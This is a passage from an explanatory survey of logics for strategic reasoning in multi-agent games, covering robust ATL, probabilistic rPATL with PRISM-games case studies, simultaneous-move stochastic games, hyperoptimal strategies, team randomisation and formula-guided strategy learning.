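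If the winner pays its own bid instead, the formula has the value −1. Against a bid of 0.3, a truthful bid of 0.6 wins but earns nothing, while a bid of 0.4 earns 0.2.

A short argument is enough for this auction, so a model checker is more useful for auctions with several rounds and complicated rules. Maubert and colleagues prove that model checking is PSPACE-complete with memoryless strategies. *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* (2022) reports the same complexity for a logic restricted to simple strategies of limited size.

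People may not find the best strategy available to them. According to *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, from the Berlin School of Economics, people persistently bid too much in second-price auctions but quickly learn the best strategy in a comparable auction that unfolds over time.

An algorithm can also search for the rules of the game. In *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms*, Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues start from an SL[F] formula that describes the desired auction and list its possible values from highest to lowest. For each value, their algorithm searches for a game that achieves it, and returns the first one it finds. No algorithm can do this for every formula, but it is possible if the propositions take values from a fixed finite set and either the available actions are fixed in advance or the agents take turns.

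### How badly a condition fails

SL[F] needs someone to assign values to the propositions, and Murano, Neider and Zimmermann (2023), in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, consider this very difficult in many practical cases. In their logics, robust ATL and robust ATL\*, propositions are simply true or false, and the grades come from the temporal operators. G p can have five values:

| Value | Meaning |
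|---|---|
| 1111 | p is always true |
| 0111 | p fails, but only finitely often |
| 0011 | p fails infinitely often, but is also true infinitely often |
| 0001 | p is true at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p is never true |

The four digits show whether G p, FG p, GF p and F p are true in the ordinary sense. The value of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ is the highest that C can guarantee for γ. In the lamp game, matching switches light the lamp. From the dark state, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G *lit* has the value 0111, since the agents can light the lamp in the first round and keep it on. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G *lit* has the value 0000 from the dark state and 0001 from the lit state, because agent 2 can keep the lamp dark in every later round.

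The grades are most useful for promises that depend on an assumption. Suppose electricity companies, the coalition U, promise a stable grid as long as consumers stay within agreed limits:

⟨⟨U⟩⟩(G *limits* → G *stable*)

In ATL\*, a single consumer who exceeds the limit once releases the companies from the promise forever. In the robust version, an implication has the value 1111 if its right side has at least as high a value as its left, and otherwise it has the right side's value. So if consumers exceed their limits, but only finitely often, the implication has the value 1111 only if the grid is unstable at most finitely often.

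Murano and colleagues write the formula with a second operator for the consumers, ⟨⟨U⟩⟩⟦C⟧. In ATL\*, an inner operator discards the strategy chosen for the outer one, so the companies' strategy would have no effect. The simpler formula, without ⟦C⟧, matches the meaning they describe because ⟨⟨U⟩⟩ already covers everything the consumers might do.

Robust ATL\* cannot express anything that ATL\* can't. For example, the grid formula has the value 1111 exactly when this ATL\* formula is true, with *l* for *limits* and *s* for *stable*:

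⟨⟨U⟩⟩((G *l* → G *s*) ∧ (FG *l* → FG *s*) ∧ (GF *l* → GF *s*) ∧ (F *l* → F *s*))

Every robust formula has such a translation of polynomial length, so model checking remains 2EXPTIME-complete. Robust ATL is strictly more expressive than ATL, because a value of at least 0011 for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G p means that C can make p true infinitely often, which ATL cannot express. Model checking for robust ATL is still P-complete.

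The five grades are coarse. If the power cuts eventually stop, G *stable* has the value 0111 whether there was one brief cut or a million long ones. Counting the failures or measuring how long they last requires payoffs.

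## Chance, random strategies and expected payoffs

In the lamp game, where the lamp comes on if two switches match, agent 1 cannot guarantee that it comes on by choosing a fixed setting for its switch. If agent 1 tosses a fair coin to set its switch, the switches match with probability 1/2 whatever agent 2 does, because agent 2 may know about the coin but not how it will land. If agent 2 wins when the switches differ, the game is matching pennies, and agent 2 can also secure a win with probability 1/2 by tossing a coin of its own.

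If agent 1 keeps tossing, the lamp is still dark after n rounds with probability at most 1/2ⁿ, so it comes on at some point with probability 1. The ATL formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F *lit* is still false because the lamp can stay dark forever, although the probability of this is 0. Agent 1 needs no memory to play this strategy.

Random choices also close the gap between the payoff one player can guarantee and the limit the other can impose on it. In the one-shot game with payoffs from the first section, agent 1 gets 3 or 0 if it plays up and 1 or 2 if it plays down, where the first number applies when agent 2 plays up. Without random choices, agent 1 can guarantee 1 unit and agent 2 can hold agent 1 to 2. If agent 1 plays up with probability 1/4, its expected payoff is 1.5 against either action. If agent 2 tosses a fair coin, agent 1 expects 1.5 whatever it does. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two amounts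 always meet in finite one-shot games when players can randomize. Since 1.5 is an average, agent 1 may still get nothing in any single round.

### Bounds on probabilities and expected totals

Chance can also affect the transitions. Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic verification of competitive stochastic systems*, define a logic for such games called rPATL, short for probabilistic ATL with rewards. It adds rewards to an earlier logic, PATL, which has only probabilities. The games are turn-based. One player chooses an action in each state, and the action fixes the probability of each possible next state. States can carry rewards of zero or more, which may stand for time, energy or money. The grammar is

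φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P⋈q[ψ] | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Rʳ⋈x[F\* φ]

ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ

where ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, r names a reward, and U≤k allows at most k steps. For example, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩P≥0.95[F≤45 *finished*] means that players 1 and 2 have a joint strategy that finishes the protocol within 45 steps with probability at least 0.95, whatever the others do.

The R operator puts a bound on the expected total reward collected before φ becomes true. The star in F\* stands for one of three symbols, which settle what happens if φ never becomes true:

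| Symbol | Total if φ never becomes true | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | infinite | time needed to finish a task |
| c | everything collected on the play | energy used, whether or not the task ends |
| 0 | zero | rewards that count only on completion |

The third kind can require memory. Chen and colleagues prove this with a small game that can be pictured as a rover collecting one sample per round. After each sample, the rover can go home or continue, but if it continues, it breaks down permanently with probability 0.1. Only samples that reach home count. A memoryless rover does best by going home with probability 1/9 after each sample, which brings back 25/9 ≈ 2.78 samples on average. A rover that counts its samples and goes home after the ninth averages 9 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 3.87. For the other two kinds, memoryless strategies without random choices are enough.

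Unlike QATL\*, rPATL has no guards, and its R operator bounds the expected total reward instead of testing the current total. One extension limits the total on individual plays, as in "with probability above 0.9, C succeeds using at most 100 units". The extension remains decidable because rewards are never negative, so an algorithm can stop counting at 100.

### Value iteration on a small game

To check a formula, the algorithm treats the coalition as one player and everyone else as its opponent, and computes the best probability or expected total that the coalition can secure. Consider a robot that wants to reach a goal while other traffic gets in its way:

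| State | Who chooses | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | robot | direct | goal 0.7, breakdown 0.3 |
| base | robot | aisle | aisle 1 |
| aisle | traffic | give way | goal 0.9, breakdown 0.1 |
| aisle | traffic | block | goal 0.4, base 0.5, breakdown 0.1 |

Value iteration starts with 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In each step it recomputes every state's value from the previous values of its successors, taking the maximum where the robot chooses and the minimum where the traffic does:

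base: max(0.7, aisle)

aisle: min(0.9, 0.4 + 0.5 × base)

| Step | Base | Aisle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 6 | 0.775 | 0.7875 |
| limit | 0.8 | 0.8 |

After k steps, the table shows the best probability of reaching the goal within k moves. With one or two moves left, the robot should take the direct route, and with three or more left it should take the aisle.

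The values approach 0.8 without reaching it, so a program has to stop at an approximation. Chen and colleagues' tool stops when no value changes by more than a chosen amount. If that amount were 0.01, the program would stop at step 8 with 0.7875 for the base and wrongly report that ⟨⟨*robot*⟩⟩P≥0.8[F *goal*] is false. The program's answer can therefore be wrong when the threshold equals the exact value.

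Model checking is in both NP and coNP for formulas without rewards of the third kind, if step limits are written in unary. In 2013 nobody knew a polynomial algorithm even for the underlying games. In 2026 Lu, Xiao and Fang found one for stochastic mean-payoff games. It also covers the formulas with probability bounds, because if the play stays at the goal once it gets there, and each round has payoff 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the expected long-run average payoff is the probability of reaching the goal. For rPATL\*, which allows any LTL formula inside P, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete.

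As in ATL, an ability operator nested inside another discards the strategies chosen for the outer one. In *Stochastic Game Logic*, Baier, Brázdil and colleagues let the inner formula keep those strategies unless it replaces them. A formula can then express that whatever strategy B picks after seeing A's, C has a reply. Model checking is undecidable for history-dependent strategies, PSPACE-complete for deterministic memoryless strategies, and in EXPSPACE for memoryless strategies that may be randomised.

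### Households that share a power supply

Chen and colleagues implemented rPATL in PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM. Their largest case study is about a scheme for reducing peaks in electricity demand. Several households share a local supply, and the cost per step of each job rises with the number of jobs running. A household starts a new job at once if the cost is below an agreed limit, and otherwise starts it only with an agreed probability.

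The model code in PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management* sets the limit at 1.5 and the price at 1 plus the number of jobs already running. A household therefore starts a job freely only if no other job is running, and otherwise starts it with probability 0.8. In each step while its job runs, the household earns 1 divided by the number of running jobs. The model covers three days of 16 steps each, with jobs of up to four steps.

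Earlier simulations showed that the scheme works well if everyone follows it. Chen and colleagues computed what coalitions of each size could secure if they could ignore the limit. Single households and small coalitions could guarantee their members more, on average, than any larger coalition could. In terms of the core, the scheme is not stable, because a household can benefit by deviating from it.

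The supply manager was then allowed to cancel one job per step whenever the cost was above the limit. This reversed the incentives and made full cooperation the best option.

| Households | States | Time to build the model | Time to check the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 743,904 | 15 s | 62 s |
| 6 | 2,384,369 | 55 s | 222 s |
| 7 | 6,241,312 | 211 s | 1,055 s |

Seven households were the most that a computer with 32 GB of memory could handle. If each additional household multiplied the number of states by 2.6, as the seventh did, 20 households would require more than a trillion states.

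In a second study, up to five sensors had to agree on the best of three targets, starting from a state where all preferred the worst. Larger coalitions recovered faster, but a single sensor did best when the coalition also had to be able to finish using at most 0.5 mJ of energy in expectation. It helps explain this result that the formula includes only the coalition's own energy use and the limit does not grow with the coalition's size.

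### Simultaneous moves

*Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) extends rPATL to players who move at the same time and have different goals. Its algorithm looks for strategies that form a Nash equilibrium from every state onwards and, among these, maximise the sum of the players' probabilities or rewards. The researchers applied it to network protocols and robot navigation. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extends the method from two coalitions to several.

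When two sides with opposite goals move simultaneously, taking a maximum or minimum over moves no longer gives a state's value. Each state is instead treated as a one-shot game whose payoffs are the current values of the possible next states. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) solves these one-shot games by linear programming and uses a constraint solver to find equilibria. According to PRISM's news page, PRISM-games 3.0 added support for simultaneous moves and equilibria in May 2020. Version 3.2 added correlated equilibria, in which a common signal may coordinate the players, in November 2023, and version 3.2.2 followed in January 2026. The underlying tool, PRISM, reached version 4.11 in October 2026.

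The hide-or-run game shows why simultaneous moves are harder. Bertrand hides behind a rock and wants to get home dry. Ada has one snowball. In each round, Bertrand hides or runs while Ada waits or throws.

| | Ada waits | Ada throws |
|---|---|---|
| **Bertrand hides** | another round | home dry |
| **Bertrand runs** | home dry | hit |

If Bertrand would get home dry with probability w given another round, his best choice is to run with probability (1 − w)/(2 − w). He succeeds with probability 1/(2 − w) whether Ada waits or throws. Starting from w = 0, value iteration gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. With k rounds, Bertrand can guarantee a success probability of k/(k + 1), so he needs 99 rounds to reach 99%.

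Without a time limit, the runner can run with probability 1/100 in every round. Ada can throw only once, and the probability that he is running in that round is at most 1/100. If she never throws, he gets home with probability 1. By choosing a probability smaller than 1/100, he can bring his chance of success as close to 1 as he wishes.

But no strategy gets Bertrand home with probability 1. If he never runs, Ada can wait forever. If his strategy has him run with positive probability in some round, Ada can throw in the first such round, which gives her a positive chance of hitting him. So ⟨⟨*Bertrand*⟩⟩P≥q[F *home*] is true for every q below 1 and false for q = 1. Game theorists call such an objective limit-sure but not almost-sure. In the lamp game, by contrast, agent 1 can win almost surely. When players take turns, any goal of this kind that is limit-sure is also almost-sure, because a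 memoryless strategy without random choices always attains the best probability.

Simultaneous moves can also make a game's value irrational, even when every probability in the rules is 0, 1/2 or 1. Suppose that whenever Bertrand hides and Ada waits, a friend of hers finds him with probability 1/2 and he loses. The value v of the game then satisfies v = 1/(2 − v/2), so v = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586. Because an algorithm can't write such a value as a fraction, it has to work with polynomial equations, using methods that are known to run in PSPACE.

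### Securing more than the value

*Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger 2026) looks at the same game from Ada's side. Her payoff is −1 if Bertrand gets home dry and 0 otherwise. Since he can make success as likely as he wishes, the value of the game to her is −1, the worst possible payoff. Yet she has a strategy that gives her an expected payoff above −1 whatever Bertrand does. She throws with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. If Bertrand ever runs with positive probability, she has a positive chance of hitting him. If he never does, there is a probability of about 0.578 that she never throws and he stays behind the rock forever, which gives her a payoff of 0.

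Asadi and colleagues call a strategy hyperoptimal if it secures strictly more than the value against every opponent. The opponent can get as close to the value as it likes but cannot reach it. Ada's strategy has to keep changing its probabilities, which takes infinite memory. She can get the same effect by secretly tossing a coin before the game. On heads she never throws, and on tails she throws with probability 1/2 in every round. (Asadi and colleagues treat this as another description of the first strategy. It is a slightly different one, since it gives 1/6 in the second round instead of 1/8, but it is hyperoptimal too.)

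Ada may have no hyperoptimal strategy even when Bertrand has no optimal one. This happens in a variant with an explosive snowball, where Ada's payoff for throwing while Bertrand hides changes to −0.5 and the value of the game is −0.5.

- Bertrand has no strategy that holds her to −0.5. If he never runs, she never throws and gets 0. If he does, she waits for the first round in which he runs with some probability p > 0 and throws, for an expected payoff of −0.5 × (1 − p).
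- Ada has no strategy that always gives her more than −0.5. If she throws with probability above 1/2 in every round, Bertrand hides until she has thrown. Otherwise he runs in the first round where her probability is 1/2 or less.

Chen and colleagues rely on the fact that in turn-based games, either C can keep a probability at q or above, or the other players can keep it below q. The same does not hold in Ada and Bertrand's game if we replace the payoff of −0.5 with an even chance that Bertrand gets home, because ⟨⟨*Bertrand*⟩⟩P≥0.5[F *home*] and ⟨⟨*Ada*⟩⟩P<0.5[F *home*] are then both false.

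Computing the value does not settle every formula. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P>q is true if the value is above q and false if it is below q. If the value equals q, the formula is true only if C has a hyperoptimal strategy. Asadi and colleagues solve this problem for two classes of games: those with only one state that play can leave, and those with no positive payoffs. In both classes, if a hyperoptimal strategy exists, there is also one that uses secret coins to choose between two memoryless strategies. The general case is open. They also describe the decidability of model checking for probabilistic ATL on games with simultaneous moves as an open question.

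### Teams without a common coin

When a coalition randomises instead of making fixed choices, the question arises of whether its members can coordinate their random choices. In *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out that PATL and PRISM-games assume they can, because both treat a coalition as a single player.

In one example, two robots carry an object to a sliding door, and an opponent chooses whether the left or right side is open. If the robots choose different sides, the object breaks. If they both choose the closed side, they try again. With a shared coin hidden from the opponent, they always choose the same side and find the open one with probability 1/2 per round, so they eventually get through with probability 1. With a private fair coin each, they break the object with probability 1/2 per round and get through with probability 1/4, so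 they eventually succeed with probability 1/3, which is the most that private strategies can guarantee.

Deciding whether a team can reach its goal with probability 1 (almost surely) takes polynomial time if its members share a coin, and is NP-complete if each member tosses a private one. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with private coins, deciding whether the team can reach its goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 (limit-surely) is also NP-complete.

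### Learning a strategy instead of verifying one

All these algorithms need a complete description of the game. When the game is too large or its rules are unknown, agents can learn by trial and error instead. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses Strategy Logic formulas to guide this learning.

Their introductory example has a ship that must get round a small grid to a harbour without meeting a pirate. Neither can see the other. No single route is safe against every pirate, since the pirate may be waiting on it. But for every strategy x of the pirate, the ship has a strategy y that works:

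⟦x⟧⟨⟨y⟩⟩(*pirate*, x)(*ship*, y)(G ¬*caught* ∧ F *harbour*)

SLICR trains a response function, which maps the opponents' strategies to a strategy for the learner. It has three main parts:

- The temporal part of the formula becomes a number that measures how clearly a run satisfies it, and this number is the reward in training.
- A neural network tries to infer the opponents' strategy from what the learner has observed.
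- A filter, which the authors call a shield, removes training runs in which the opponents seem to act purely at random.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested the method on a predator-prey game, a football simulator and small StarCraft battles. They compared response functions with single strategies meant to work against all opponents, and tested each approach against opponents from training and against new ones. The table gives median results for football, in goals, and for StarCraft, in percentages of battles won.

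| Task | Response, known opponents | Response, new opponents | Single strategy, known | Single strategy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, chasers only | 47 | 37 | 12 | 14 |
| Football, two defenders | 40 | 44 | 24 | 12 |
| StarCraft, map 3m | 99 | 89 | 96 | 87 |
| StarCraft, map 2s3z | 98 | 98 | 98 | 92 |
| StarCraft, map 3s_vs_3z | 100 | 86 | 98 | 87 |

Adapting to the opponent helped a lot in football but little in StarCraft. SLICR also beat LIAM, an earlier method that models opponents without a formula to guide it. The largest difference was on the last map, where SLICR won about 90% of battles against new opponents in one training setup and LIAM rarely won.

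None of these scores guarantees success against every strategy, as ⟦x⟧ requires. Training and testing use a finite set of opponents and the objective averages over them, so a strategy can score 99% and still lose every time to an opponent outside the set. Runs end after a fixed number of steps, so G *safe* means safe only until then. Rafieioskouei and colleagues prove that a perfect learner would maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, but they have to assume that higher rewards always go with a higher probability of success and that the learner's observations fully reveal the opponents' strategy.

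The second assumption fails in their own example. The ship sees only its own position, so its observations are the same whatever the pirate does, until the pirate catches it. The formula is true because the ship may choose its route after learning the pirate's strategy, but a ship at sea has no way to learn that strategy.
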